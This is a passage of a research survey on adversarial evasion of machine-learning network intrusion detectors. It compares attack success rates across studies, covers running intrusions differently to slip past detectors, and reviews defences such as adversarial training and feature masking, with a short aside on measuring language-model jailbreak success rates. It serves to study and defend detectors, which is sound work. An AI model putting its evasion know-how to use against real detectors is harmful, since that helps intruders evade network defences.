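elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, agree that outsiders can't normally query a network detector and call white-box access highly unrealistic. They test with it anyway, on the reasoning that a detector which withstands a generous attacker will do at least as well against a realistic one. *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* goes further and states that models which withstand white-box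 attacks necessarily resist black-box ones. This is true of the best possible white-box attack, but not always of PGD, as the results of Zaro's query search showed.

### Four levels of practicality

elShehaby and Matrawy rank evasion experiments on four levels, from least to most practical:

- At level 1, the researcher changes features and ignores the relations between them, as Piplai and colleagues did.
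- At level 2, the researcher changes features but respects those relations, as in the MoEvA2 tests by Simonetto and colleagues.
- At level 3, the researcher changes traffic and the connection still works, but the intrusion loses its purpose. The slow attack with a 32-second gap is an example.
- At level 4, the researcher changes traffic and both the connection and the intrusion's purpose survive.

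The levels rank how realistic the change is, not how much the attacker knows. A level 4 experiment could still give the attacker full access to the model.

They ran a level 4 test on captures of real malware traffic, using a published method that adds a little padding to packets. The method is "blind", meaning that it uses no information about the detector. These are the attack success rates before any defence:

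| Detector | TCP traffic | UDP traffic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain neural network | 0% | 0% |
| Random forest | 0% | 0% |
| Convolutional network | 0% | 38.4% |
| Support vector machine | 22.5% | 39.4% |

A support vector machine separates classes with a boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side, and here the boundary was linear.

In their level 2 test, on UNSW-NB15 records, Carlini and Wagner's method had the 59.7% success rate given in the earlier section on counting. ZOO succeeded in 19.8% of attempts. The dataset, the detectors and the attacker's knowledge all differed between the tests, so the results don't show that realism lowers the success rate. The zero success rates are also weak evidence of robustness, because a blind method tries one kind of change without tailoring it to the detector.

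Verkerken and colleagues also question tests that pad packets in a saved capture. Larger packets use more bandwidth, so on a live network they might arrive in a different order or at different times than in the edited file. The exporter would then compute a different record from the one the researcher tested. The four levels do not separate editing a capture from generating new traffic, so level 4 can include both kinds of test.

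### Running the intrusion differently

Verkerken and colleagues argue that an intruder who expected detection would first try running the intrusion in a slightly different way. They call this a "host-space perturbation", where a host is any machine on the network. The intruder replaces one set of operations with another that achieves the same goal from the same machines, without gaining extra privileges. The new version is not guaranteed to evade the detector.

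The team then looked for earlier experiments of this kind in 316 papers connected to six well-known works on machine learning and security. Of these, 201 tested evasion or similar attacks on network detectors, and two researchers checked where each paper made its changes. Only 12 of the 201 collected original network data, and none changed what the attacker does on their own machine.

One possible exception is a 2024 study by Catillo and colleagues that delayed traffic through the attacking machine's network settings. This requires administrator rights and also slows the machine's harmless traffic. Verkerken and colleagues could not find a description of what the attacker was assumed to be able to do. They also acknowledge that their way of selecting papers may have missed some.

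For their own tests, they took a password-guessing tool whose traffic appears in both Canadian datasets and made a minor change in how they ran it. The tool still guessed passwords, and the change needed no extra privileges. Neither dataset contains traffic from the changed version, so they generated it in a network simulator set up to resemble the original testbeds. They used the corrected datasets and kept false-positive rates below 0.1%. The neural detector's results were:

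| Training data | Detection rate before the change | Detection rate after the change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIC-IDS2017, benign traffic and the original version | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| CIC-IDS2017, benign traffic and all malicious traffic | Over 99.9% (all malicious traffic) | Under 0.1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018, benign traffic and the original version | 100% | 0.0% |

The other detectors did not all fail in the same way. A set of boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, caught 98.6% of the changed flows when it had trained on only one kind of malicious traffic from CIC-IDS2017. Its detection rate fell below 0.1% when the team trained it on the more varied set of all malicious traffic in that dataset.

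The simulator could have caused part of the drop, since its traffic might differ from the dataset's for reasons unrelated to the change. The team also ran the unchanged tool in the simulator under 24 combinations of delay, loss and other network conditions. All but one of the detectors still caught between 72.9% and 99.3% of the flows. Simulated traffic was therefore somewhat harder to recognise, but this cannot account for the neural detectors' fall to zero. The exception, a random forest trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018, caught nothing, so its failure on the changed version may be weak evidence of the change's effect.

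They repeated the experiment on a real home network with more than 35 active devices. They recorded 12 hours of ordinary traffic, ran both versions of the tool from a laptop against another device, and trained separate detectors on each version. Every detector was close to perfect on the version it had trained on. These are the detection rates on the other version:

| Detector | Trained on the original, tested on the changed version | Trained on the changed version, tested on the original |
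| --- | --- | --- |
| Neural network | 0% | 100% |
| Support vector machine | 49% | 100% |
| Three tree-based detectors | 0% | 0% |

A neural network trained on the original version missed every flow from the changed version, but one trained on the changed version missed nothing. The same two kinds of traffic can therefore give a success rate of 100% or 0%, depending on which was in the training data.

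The team also tried two other password-guessing tools in the simulator. The neural detectors caught more than 89% of the flows from one tool on both datasets. For the other tool, the detector trained on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 caught 87.9% of the flows, and the one trained on CIC-IDS2017 caught less than a third. Replacing the whole program sometimes affected the detector less than a minor change to the original one, so the effort a change takes is a poor guide to its effect on the score.

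Most of these tests concern password guessing, and all of them use detectors that work on flow records. An organisation might train its detector on more than one version of a common tool, which would probably reduce the effect.

### Slight for the attacker, large in the record

From the intruder's side, the change in these experiments is about as small as possible, but it altered the flow records a lot. Several timing features were at least four times as large in one version as in the other, and several rates differed by half or more. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, a fourfold increase in a typical feature would be an ε of about 0.43, more than twice the largest budget that Zaro considers plausible.

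Verkerken and colleagues could not predict these differences even though they knew how the tool worked. They tried to imitate one version by multiplying or dividing the other's packet and byte counts and updating the dependent features. The edited records were consistent, and the neural network and the support vector machine gave the same results on them as on the real traffic. The three tree-based detectors caught none of the edited records, although they had caught nearly all of the corresponding real flows. A researcher who relied on the edited records would have wrongly reported that the attack completely evaded these three detectors.

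The main result can be read as a failure to generalise. The detector had learned to recognise one version of the tool, and the other version looks like a different kind of traffic. When the researchers plotted the flows by similarity, the two versions formed separate clusters. Nobody searched for a weakness in the detector, and someone who wasn't trying to evade it could have run either version. This resembles the detector's failure on an unseen attack family more than its failure on a record altered by PGD.

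Apruzzese and colleagues took a similar view in 2021. They wrote that an attacker could evade a detector with a completely new variant absent from the training data, but that this would "defeat the purpose" of adversarial attacks, which rely on small modifications. Giovanni Apruzzese, the first author, also co-wrote the 2026 study, which takes the opposite position.

On the other reading, this is evasion in the full sense, because the intruder expects a detector, deliberately changes something, still guesses the passwords and no longer triggers the alert. Verkerken and colleagues point out that security researchers already use "adversarial perturbation" for small edits to malware or phishing pages that cause large changes in the features. They see no reason to exclude changes in how an intruder runs a program. They also think such changes satisfy the constraints set out by Pierazzi and colleagues,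 since the intruder changes the attack itself.

Failure to generalise better explains why the detector missed the flows. When the team added 80% of the changed version's flows to the training data, the detectors caught more than 99.9% of the remaining 20%, with no loss elsewhere. This is what we would expect if the original training data had lacked the right examples. The remaining flows probably resembled the added ones closely, though, so the test does not show whether the detectors would recognise another changed version. Verkerken and colleagues warn that one round of retraining cannot cover every way to run an intrusion.

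The meaning of a success rate depends on the reading chosen. The changed version produces new flows, so there are no original flows to pair them with, and E / D cannot be counted flow by flow. Dividing the two detection rates from CIC-IDS2017 gives a success rate of 100%, but this compares two sets of traffic and does not correspond to any ε. A detector that keeps its detection rate at every budget up to 0.2 could still miss the changed version completely. To test for such failures, researchers would need a list of the ways an intruder could run each intrusion, not a larger budget.

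### What real attackers are known to do

None of these experiments shows what real intruders do. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or gradient calculations. This is only weak evidence that such attacks do not happen, because a successful evasion raises no alert, and a victim who discovers the intrusion later may never learn why the detector missed it.

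The researchers also obtained data from a security company that used deep learning to detect phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 pages, which experts had to review by hand. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest and found techniques that had been known for decades. These pages support the view that real attackers succeed by using inputs unlike the training data or old tricks, rather than by calculating small changes.

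But they are web pages, not network flows, and the sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. It therefore leaves out any page that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, and those could well include carefully computed evasions.

A 2021 contest gives a little more evidence about how people work when they face a classifier. Contestants had to get phishing pages past a detector they could only query, using as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The third-placed team submitted first and the winners last, so the number of queries did not reflect how long the work took. Contestants may work differently from criminals, but the result suggests that knowledge of the domain can replace computation.

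The presentation of this research ends with the question of whether real attackers compute gradients, and the answer "We cannot prove it (yet)." In 2026 elShehaby and Matrawy still saw no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detectors. There is also no direct evidence that intruders would sooner run an intrusion differently. Verkerken and colleagues showed that running it differently can defeat a detector, and they argued that real intruders would try this first because it takes few resources and is within their reach.

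## When two success rates can be compared

Researchers use attack success rates to rank detectors and evasion methods, and some of the rankings contradict each other. One 2026 study reported that a random forest lost 73 percentage points of accuracy when its inputs changed by ε = 0.01. In another study, random forests still detected 99.8% of malicious flows after changes of up to ε = 0.5. These results conflict only if the two numbers measure the same thing.

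### What a success rate estimates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets out when comparisons of attack success rates are sound. It deals with language models, where a "jailbreak" is a way of getting a model to comply with a harmful request, and the attack success rate is the share of requests for which the jailbreak worked.

Suppose that in a medical trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. Doctors care about future patients, so they use the two percentages as estimates of survival rates in a wider population. If the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three, the comparison would be meaningless however many patients took part.

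A success rate is an estimate in the same sense. The quantity it estimates is a probability:

α = P( s(x′) = 1 ), where x is a case from the population D and x′ is its altered version, made under conditions C

Here s is the success test, which returns 1 for a success, and C covers what the attacker knows, may change and may try. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison is meaningful if the two quantities are worth comparing ("conceptual coherence") and each rate measures its own quantity accurately ("measurement validity").

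In one published comparison, a jailbreak method scored 89% and an older one scored 31%, but the newer method had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98%. A flow detector normally gives the same record the same score every time, so resubmitting an unaltered flow gains nothing. But a study that restarts PGD many times and counts any success has a similar advantage over a study that runs it once.

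Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found that which of eight methods ranked first depended on the scoring procedure. One method ranked first at 96.0% under one procedure and last at 2.7% under another.

### The population of flows

For flow records, the population is the set of malicious flows under test, including the mix of intrusion types and the rule for which flows count. Results for Zaro's convolutional network show how much the population can affect the success rate. With randomly split data, the network's detection rate fell from 99.9% on unaltered flows to a low of 90.9% at budgets up to 0.2, a success rate of about 9%. When the test flows came from later in each capture than the training flows, it fell from 96.2% to 80.3%, a success rate of about 17%. The network design, evasion methods and budgets were the same in both cases.

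Two detectors tested on one dataset can still have success rates that cover different sets of flows, because a rate calculated as E / D counts only the flows that each detector caught before the alteration. In an invented example, detector A catches 990 of 1,000 malicious flows, and detector B catches 700 of those 990. After the alteration, each detector misses 70 of the 700 flows that both had caught. A also misses 145 of the 290 that only A had caught.

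| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caught before alteration | 990 | 700 |
| Newly missed | 215 | 70 |
| Success rate, E / D | 21.7% | 10% |
| Success rate on the 700 shared flows | 10% | 10% |
| Still caught after alteration | 775 | 630 |

Detector B does no better than detector A on any flow that both detect, and it misses more intrusions overall, even though it looks twice as robust. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) avoids this problem for malicious programs by testing only those that every model detects at the same false-positive rate. This leaves out what only the better detector catches, so a study should also report how many each detector catches in total.

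### The success test

Most experiments on flow records check only whether the detector's answer changed, and not whether the intrusion still works. Chouldechova and colleagues treat such a check as an imperfect judge. If the judge accepts a share T of the real successes and a share F of the real failures, then on average

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

In their example, two systems have the same true α of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the measured rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if, for example, the judge counts 90% of successes and 30% of failures as successes on one system, but 76% and 16% on the other.

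A check that uses only the detector's output accepts every real evasion, so T is 1. It also accepts records that no working intrusion could produce. Suppose two methods each produce a working evasion for 20% of flows. The first changes mostly timing, and 10% of its failures are impossible records that the detector calls benign. The second changes byte totals, and 75% of its failures are such records. The measured success rates are 28% and 80%, although the methods are equally useful to an intruder. The experiments by Espindola and colleagues came close to this case, because two versions of FGSM had nearly the same success rate but only one left most records consistent.

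### The attacker's conditions

Studies usually state ε, but the same ε can be a modest change in one dataset and a huge one in another. *TabAttackBench* (2025), which tests evasion methods on tables of numbers, finds the ε beyond which the success rate stops rising for each model and dataset. These values vary so much that the paper calls direct comparison across models and datasets "methodologically unsound". It therefore uses the most common of these values for each method, which is 0.3 for FGSM and PGD and 1 for DeepFool and for Carlini and Wagner's method. This makes the settings uniform, but the relative size of the change still differs between datasets.

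Success rates also depend on the software used to run the attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) compared 102 attacks on nine image classifiers. It scored each attack by how close its results came, over a range of budgets, to the best achieved by any tested attack. APGD, a variant of PGD, scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. The paper attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss function. Two studies that name the same attack may therefore have used versions of very different strength, and a detector tested with the weaker one will look more robust.

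### Two random forests

Raj, Bastian and colleagues, in *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, trained three detectors on ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. The random forest was the most accurate on unaltered test flows, at 99.98%. They attacked it by transfer, using FGSM changes computed on a neural network, and its accuracy fell to 26.8% at ε = 0.01 and 26.6% at ε = 0.1. They argue that a forest's decisions depend on fixed cut-off values, which inputs can cross after even tiny changes, and they recommend against using one where attackers try to evade detection.

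Zaro tested forests with the same kind of attack, using FGSM and PGD changes prepared on a separate neural network. The forests detected every altered flow, to the precision reported, at every budget up to 0.5. The query search, which uses the forests' scores, reduced the detection rate only to 99.8%. A search designed for trees, which tries values just either side of each cut-off, reduced it to 99.3%.

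An exact search confirmed that the forests were robust to these changes. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015) showed in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* that evading a set of decision trees can be written as an optimisation problem. Each tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the duration is below 3 seconds. The solver looks for a permitted combination of answers that brings the total score below the threshold, and it can prove that none exists. An ordinary search gives only a lower bound on the number of flows that can evade, but this method can also give an upper bound. At ε = 0.5, Zaro found that between 98.8% and 99.3% of the sampled flows would be detected whatever the permitted change. At ε = 0.2, at least 99.8% would be.

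The two experiments differ in nearly every other respect:

| | Raj and colleagues | Zaro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dataset | ACI-IoT-2023 | Corrected CIC-IDS2017 |
| Features in each record | 30, including flow identifier, ports and timestamp | 82, without those fields |
| Features altered | All 30 | 42 that the attacker could influence |
| Rescaling | Standard deviations of the raw values | Standard deviations after taking logarithms |
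| Flows altered | All test flows, benign ones included | Malicious flows only |
| Measure | Accuracy over 12 classes | Detection rate |
| Decision rule | Class with the most votes | Threshold at a 1% false-positive rate |
| Forest's result | 26.8% at ε = 0.01 | 99.8% at ε = 0.5 |

### What the 73 points measure

The test set in Raj and colleagues' experiment has 246,283 flows, of which 66,299 (26.9%) are benign. A detector that called every flow benign would therefore have an accuracy of 26.9%, almost exactly the forest's accuracy on the altered inputs. The forest's average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell to about 0.11, and the same detector would also get 0.11. The forest was probably calling nearly everything benign, though this is inferred from the totals. Raj and colleagues say that its classification of benign traffic failed too. They may mean its precision, since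 about three-quarters of the flows that such a detector calls benign are malicious.

If this is right, the 73-point loss in accuracy is simply the share of malicious flows in the test set. A forest that behaved the same way on a test set with 90% benign traffic would lose only 10 points, even though its detection rate would be close to zero, so accuracy would understate the failure. Using Zaro's measure would widen the gap between the two studies.

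### Possible reasons for the gap

Differences in the lists of features may explain much of the gap between two success rates. If timestamps in a dataset have a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 is about 14 minutes, which could move a flow out of a short scheduled attack and into ordinary traffic. If destination ports have a standard deviation of 15,000, the same ε shifts the port by 150. A flow to port 22, the usual port for remote login, would then go to port 172, and the intruder would no longer reach the service.

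Roy and Minu (2026), in *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection*, give some evidence that forests rely on timestamps when they can. In their dataset, each type of attack has its own recording period. When they added timestamps to the features, the forest's F1 score, averaged over the benign and malicious classes, rose from 92.59% to 97.37%, while a neural network's fell from 92.55% to 84.07%. A tree needs only two thresholds to isolate a period of time. A forest that had learned such periods could fail after a small timestamp shift that might not affect a network trained on the same data. However, Roy and Minu used a different dataset and did not try to evade their detectors. Their results without timestamps also varied by about eight points between data splits, so the forest's gain is uncertain.

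The rescaling could also mean that the smaller ε makes the larger change. Raj and colleagues describe ε = 0.01 as 1% of the feature's range, but with their rescaling it is 1% of a standard deviation. If flow durations have a standard deviation of 25 seconds, that is a quarter of a second. Adding a quarter of a second is negligible for a one-minute session, but it would make a port-scan flow lasting half a millisecond about 500 times longer, and subtracting it would make the duration negative. Port scans make up 36% of the test flows. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, ε = 0.5 makes a typical feature only five times larger.

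The number of trees that must vote benign for an attack to succeed depends on the decision rule. Suppose benign flows rarely get malicious votes from more than 5% of a forest's trees. A threshold that allows 1% false alarms could then be as low as 5%, and an intruder would need nearly every tree to vote benign. If the forest picks the class with the most votes, about half of the trees is enough.

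Zaro had not expected the forests to resist evasion so well, because Kantchelian and colleagues had found tree-based classifiers of handwritten digits extremely easy to evade. Zaro suggests the reason is that many of the forests' splits use replies and control flags, which the attacker was not allowed to change, but did not test this.

Neither study tests which difference explains the gap. An experimenter could first retrain the forest from Raj and colleagues without identifiers and timestamps, then repeat the test while allowing changes to only some of the remaining features. Until someone does this, the two results do not support a general claim about whether random forests are easy to evade.

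Raj and colleagues also report a score called CLEVER, which is meant to estimate the smallest change that would make a model misclassify a record. Their formula, however, averages the distances between 100 flows of one class. It does not include the detector, so the score is the same for every detector and cannot show which one is harder to evade. The score is not a valid measure of robustness because it describes how spread out the test flows are.

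### The neural detectors

The neural network results also conflict. Raj and colleagues recommend their "CNN", which kept 95.5% accuracy under FGSM and 85.4% under PGD at ε = 0.01, while their forest failed. In Zaro's experiment, the forests resisted attack and the convolutional network was the weakest of the four detectors. The two networks have very different architectures. Raj and colleagues' "CNN" consists of six fully connected layers, whereas Zaro's has two layers of sliding filters.

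These are the detection rates of Zaro's neural detectors on altered malicious flows:

| | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest rate in any test, ε up to 0.2 | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| White-box PGD, ε = 0.5 | 22.0% | 82.4% |
| PGD prepared on another network, ε = 0.5 | 75.8% | 97.4% |

The convolutional network's detection rate at ε = 0.5 could be 22% or 76%, depending only on whether the attacker had access to its weights. A paper that tested it by transfer and another that used white-box PGD would report rates that seem to conflict.

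Separate training runs of one design also gave very different results. The convolutional network detected 7.1% of altered flows in its worst run and 31.5% in its best under the query search at ε = 0.5. The 95% confidence interval for the transformer under white-box PGD extends 16 points on either side of its average. Raj and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so a small difference between two of their networks could be due to chance.

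The lowest rates, 90.9% and 94.6%, come mostly from denial-of-service flows, which are plentiful. When Zaro took the worst result for each of the six families and weighted the families equally, the rates were 84.7% and 88.4%.

### Fifteen detectors on one dataset

Alatawi removed some of these differences by testing fifteen detectors on the same dataset with the same altered records. The records come from NF-UQ-NIDS, which merges several datasets into one format. Alatawi rescaled each feature to between 0 and 1 and used eight evasion methods. The average attack recall, or detection rate, fell from 87% to 67%.

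As the earlier section on counting explained, the 67% covers both altered and unaltered attack records. The last column below uses the published totals to estimate the rate for altered records alone. Because the published rates have only two decimal places, these estimates could be off by about two points.

| Detector | Unaltered records | Published rate "after attack" | Altered records only (estimate) |
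| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 91% | 80% | 68% |
| Random forest | 97% | 65% | 29% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| Feed-forward network | 92% | 57% | 18% |

The random forest and linear discriminant analysis detect about the same share of altered records. The forest appears far less robust because its published detection rate falls by 32 points, compared with only 7 for the linear method. The linear method lost less because it had caught less than half of the attacks before they were altered.

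The feed-forward network's low rate has a different cause. Alatawi prepared the changes on that network, so its row is for a white-box attack, while the other fourteen are for transfer attacks. The multilayer perceptron, a similar kind of network, kept 68%. These two rows cannot show which architecture is harder to evade, because the attacker had full access to only one of them.

Alatawi's averages also depend on the choice of attack methods. Each of the eight methods contributed the same number of altered records, so JSMA, which rarely transferred, counts as much as each of PGD, FGSM and DeepFool, whose median success rates were between 82% and 88%. Adding more weak methods would lower the average without making any detector harder to evade.

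To rank detectors, Alatawi combines three numbers into a Robustness Index:

RI = (balanced accuracy + macro-F1 − attack success rate + 1) / 3

Balanced accuracy is the share of correct answers in each class, averaged over the classes, and macro-F1 is the average F1 score over the classes. A detector with 0.9 for both and an attack success rate of 30% gets an index of 0.83. A detector with 0.75 for both and an attack success rate of zero gets the same index, but would probably raise many false alarms. An operator could not tell from the index which of the two it was buying.

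Zaro suggests that restricting which features the attacker can change protects a forest. The results are consistent with this, since Zaro's forest did well and Alatawi's did badly. Alatawi let the attack methods change the whole record, as Raj and colleagues did. The three studies differ in so many ways that they are weak evidence for this explanation, but a controlled test would be easy to run.

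### Intrusions the detector never saw in training

All of these rates are for altered versions of known intrusions. Zaro also measured detection of unseen attack families, using the same data, detectors and false-positive rate. For each of six families, Zaro retrained every detector on benign traffic and the other five families, reset the threshold on benign traffic, and counted how many unaltered flows from the left-out family raised an alert.

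| Family left out of training | Random forest | XGBoost (boosted trees) | Convolutional network | Transformer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denial of service | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Distributed denial of service | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Port scan | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| Password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| Web attack | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |
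| Average | 76.2% | 40.2% | 25.8% | 22.8% |

On average, the neural detectors found 25.8% and 22.8% of the flows in unseen families at a 1% false-positive rate. Most of each average comes from distributed denial of service, which probably resembles the ordinary denial-of-service traffic that remained in training. Without it, the averages are about 11% and 7%. The botnet and web-attack rows come from only 221 and 32 test flows per run, and Zaro draws no conclusion from either row alone.

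Whether a detector recognises a new family can depend on which flows were in its training sample. The transformer detected 88.2% of unseen botnet flows in one run and none in the other four. The random forest detected more than 80% of unseen port scans in two runs and about 25% in the other three.

Some of these families are hard to separate from benign traffic at this threshold. Zaro tested two anomaly detectors, which train only on benign traffic and flag whatever looks unusual, and the detectors caught 10.5% and 4.6% of the unseen flows. Benign traffic includes many odd flows, and an intrusion has to look stranger than 99% of benign flows to raise an alert. AUC can mislead for the same reason. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.949 on unseen port scans, so a port scan usually scored higher than a benign flow, but only 9.7% of the scans scored above the threshold.

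*Multi-Level Distributional Entropy from Flow Summary Statistics for Explainable Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports an even worse result on CIC-IDS2017, where its random forest and boosted trees detected none of 159 flows from two unseen families, botnet and infiltration. The average F1 score, weighted by class size, stayed above 0.97 because 99.9% of the test flows were benign. Zaro's forest caught 94% of unseen botnet flows in the corrected version of the same dataset. The conditions for comparing success rates also apply to these detection rates, and the two studies used different decision thresholds and left out different families.

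### Why resistance to small changes does not predict detection of new intrusions

For each detector, the lowest detection rate on altered flows at budgets up to 0.2 was higher than the average detection rate on unseen families, by 24 points for the random forest, 60 for XGBoost, 65 for the convolutional network and 72 for the transformer. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which Zaro tested with fewer runs and without the transformer, the gaps were between 17 and 68 points.

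The two rates estimate different quantities. With t as the alert threshold, they are:

- Robustness is the share of known malicious flows x for which every permitted x + δ scores above t.
- New-family detection is the share of flows z from an unseen family that score above t.

High robustness fixes the detector's answer only within a small region around each known flow. A flow from a new family normally lies outside all of those regions, so the robustness test does not constrain its score.

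For example, suppose a detector's only feature is the rescaled packet rate, and it raises an alert when the rate is above 1. Every flood in its training data has a rate of at least 3. If an attacker may change the rate by at most 0.2, these floods stay at 2.8 or more and still raise an alert. Password guessing with a rate of 0.3 never does, because the detector learned to flag only high packet rates.

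The reverse can also happen. A detector might flag anything slightly outside the range of normal traffic, say any packet rate above 1 or below −1. It would catch a new intrusion with a rate of −4. But a known intrusion with a rate of 1.1 could evade it if its rate were lowered by 0.2. This detector is better than the first at finding new intrusions and worse at resisting small changes.

Zaro planned to use altered flows as a substitute for new attacks and added the unseen families only to check that the substitute worked. Flows made by mixing the records of two known families were also a poor substitute. The convolutional network detected 90.8% of them, a far higher share than it detected from a new family, probably because the mixtures still resemble known intrusions.

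Robustness to altered flows also only roughly predicted how well the four detectors recognised new families. Tree-based detectors beat neural ones on both measures, but robustness did not predict the order within either pair. The random forest and XGBoost both kept 99.7% detection when flows were altered, yet XGBoost caught about half as many flows from unseen families. The transformer was more robust than the convolutional network but slightly worse at recognising new families. With only four detectors, the rank correlation of 0.60 between the two measures could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21).

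## What a lower success rate shows about a defence

Researchers usually judge a defence by how far it lowers the attack success rate, and some published reductions are large. On UNSW-NB15, elShehaby and Matrawy tested a version of Carlini and Wagner's method that respects traffic rules. It succeeded in 59.70% of attempts against an undefended detector, 3.89% after they trained the detector on altered records, and 0% after they masked the features an attacker can change. Alatawi reports a fall in the average rate from 0.41 to 0.03.

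A lower attack success rate does not by itself show that a detector is safer. Attacks would have a 0% success rate against a detector that raised an alert for every flow. Judging the defence also requires knowing which alterations the researchers tried against the defended detector, what the attacker knew about the defence, and how many unaltered intrusions the detector still catches.

### Training on altered examples

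Adversarial training adds altered malicious records, correctly labelled, to the training data, so that the network learns to raise alerts for them too. In its full form it solves one problem inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner search finds the permitted change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer search adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the changed records. Because the weights keep changing, the inner search has to start again for every batch of records.

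A version that takes less computation makes the altered records once and retrains the detector on them. elShehaby and Matrawy generated 12,666 altered records from a training set of 27,544, which took 40 to 44 minutes per method. They then tested the detector with the same methods. Carlini and Wagner's method succeeded in 82 of 2,110 attempts, and ZOO, which estimates gradients from queries, succeeded in 17. elShehaby and Matrawy warn that this training protects mainly against the kinds of attack it includes.

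Retraining a detector on altered records can protect it unevenly, even against the methods used to alter them. When Alatawi retrained detectors on records altered by eight methods, the average attack success rate fell from 56% (the starting figure in the paper's results) to 25%. The rate fell to 5% for PGD and 3% for FGSM, but it was still 44% for ZOO and 39% for the L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's method, both of which were used to make the training data.

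Alatawi also trained a classifier to identify the method used to alter a record. It was right 97% of the time and almost perfect for FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and ZOO, so these methods leave recognisable patterns. FGSM, for example, moves nearly every feature by exactly ε. A detector could achieve a low attack success rate by learning such patterns without getting better at recognising intrusions, and a test that reuses the training methods would not show whether this had happened. Haroon and Ali, who trained a group of classifiers on altered records, used a better design that divides the evasion methods into seen and unseen ones.

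Catillo and colleagues doubt that FGSM training prepares a detector for changes to real traffic, and they call for more basic research on defending against such changes. The botnet experiments described earlier were more encouraging, but they tested only edits to flow records.

Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, used the full form of adversarial training on UNSW-NB15 and assumed an attacker with access to the network's weights. They compared a plain network, standard adversarial training and their own extension of it, with a budget of ε = 0.3:

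| Network | Accuracy on unaltered records | FGSM success | PGD success | Transfer success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | 94.2% | 87.5% | 91.1% | 84.7% |
| Standard adversarial training | 94.9% | 73.0% | 71.3% | 61.7% |
| Extended version | 95.0% | 68.6% | 66.8% | 57.5% |

"Success" here is one minus the accuracy over all records, so it includes benign records and errors the network would have made anyway. Even so, about two-thirds of the altered records fooled the best network, against 3% in Alatawi's best result. The datasets and budgets differ, but so do the attacks, since Alatawi prepared every altered record on a separate network, not on the defended detectors.

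The PGD rates in the table are probably too low. The settings list ten steps of 0.01, which can move a feature by at most 0.1 from its random starting point, although the budget allows 0.3. PGD beat FGSM on the plain network but did worse on both defended ones, where a thorough search should have done at least as well.

It is also unclear why the extension helped. It penalises layers whose outputs shift a lot under attack, and the network learns the weight of each penalty. By the end of training both weights had fallen from 1 to about −19, so training was rewarding these shifts instead of penalising them. The gain of about four points may therefore come from other parts of the method.

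### Combining several models

A group of models that vote should be harder to evade than a single model, because a change that fools one may not fool another. This reasoning fails if the models share a weakness, and the success of transfer attacks suggests that they often do.

Alatawi tried three ways of combining nine of the detectors that did best on unaltered traffic. The attack success rate was 0.60 with a majority vote, 0.55 when the models' probabilities were averaged, and 0.52 when a further model learned to combine their outputs. The average for single detectors was 0.56, so combining them made almost no difference overall. PGD had a success rate of 0.98 against the combined detectors, but they did better against two of the weaker attacks, JSMA and the L∞ version of Carlini and Wagner's, which had rates of 0.13 and 0.09.

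The overall success rate of 0.03 comes from a group of boosted-tree models trained on altered records. The models label each flow "normal", "attack" or "adversarial", and an altered flow evades them only if they label it normal. The success rate was zero for every method except ZOO, which succeeded 27% of the time. Voting alone had little effect, so most of the improvement probably comes from training on altered records. Those records came from the same eight methods and the same stand-in network as the test records.

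### Removing or masking features

If a detector ignores every feature that an attacker can change, the attacker cannot alter its score, whatever method they use and however much they know. This is stronger than protection inferred from a failed search for evasive inputs, but it requires a correct list of the features an attacker can change.

elShehaby and Matrawy built their list with a score between 0 and 1 for each feature. The score is the fifth root of the product of five ratings:

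- whether the feature is an address, protocol or other value that the connection depends on (0 if so)
- how many values it can take (from 0.5 for two values up to 1 for more than 255)
- how many other features it is correlated with (0.5 + 0.5 / 2ⁿ for n features)
- whether the attacker can reach it, which is often not the case for replies (0, 0.5 or 1)
- whether changing it means changing the whole flow, as with an average (0.5 if so)

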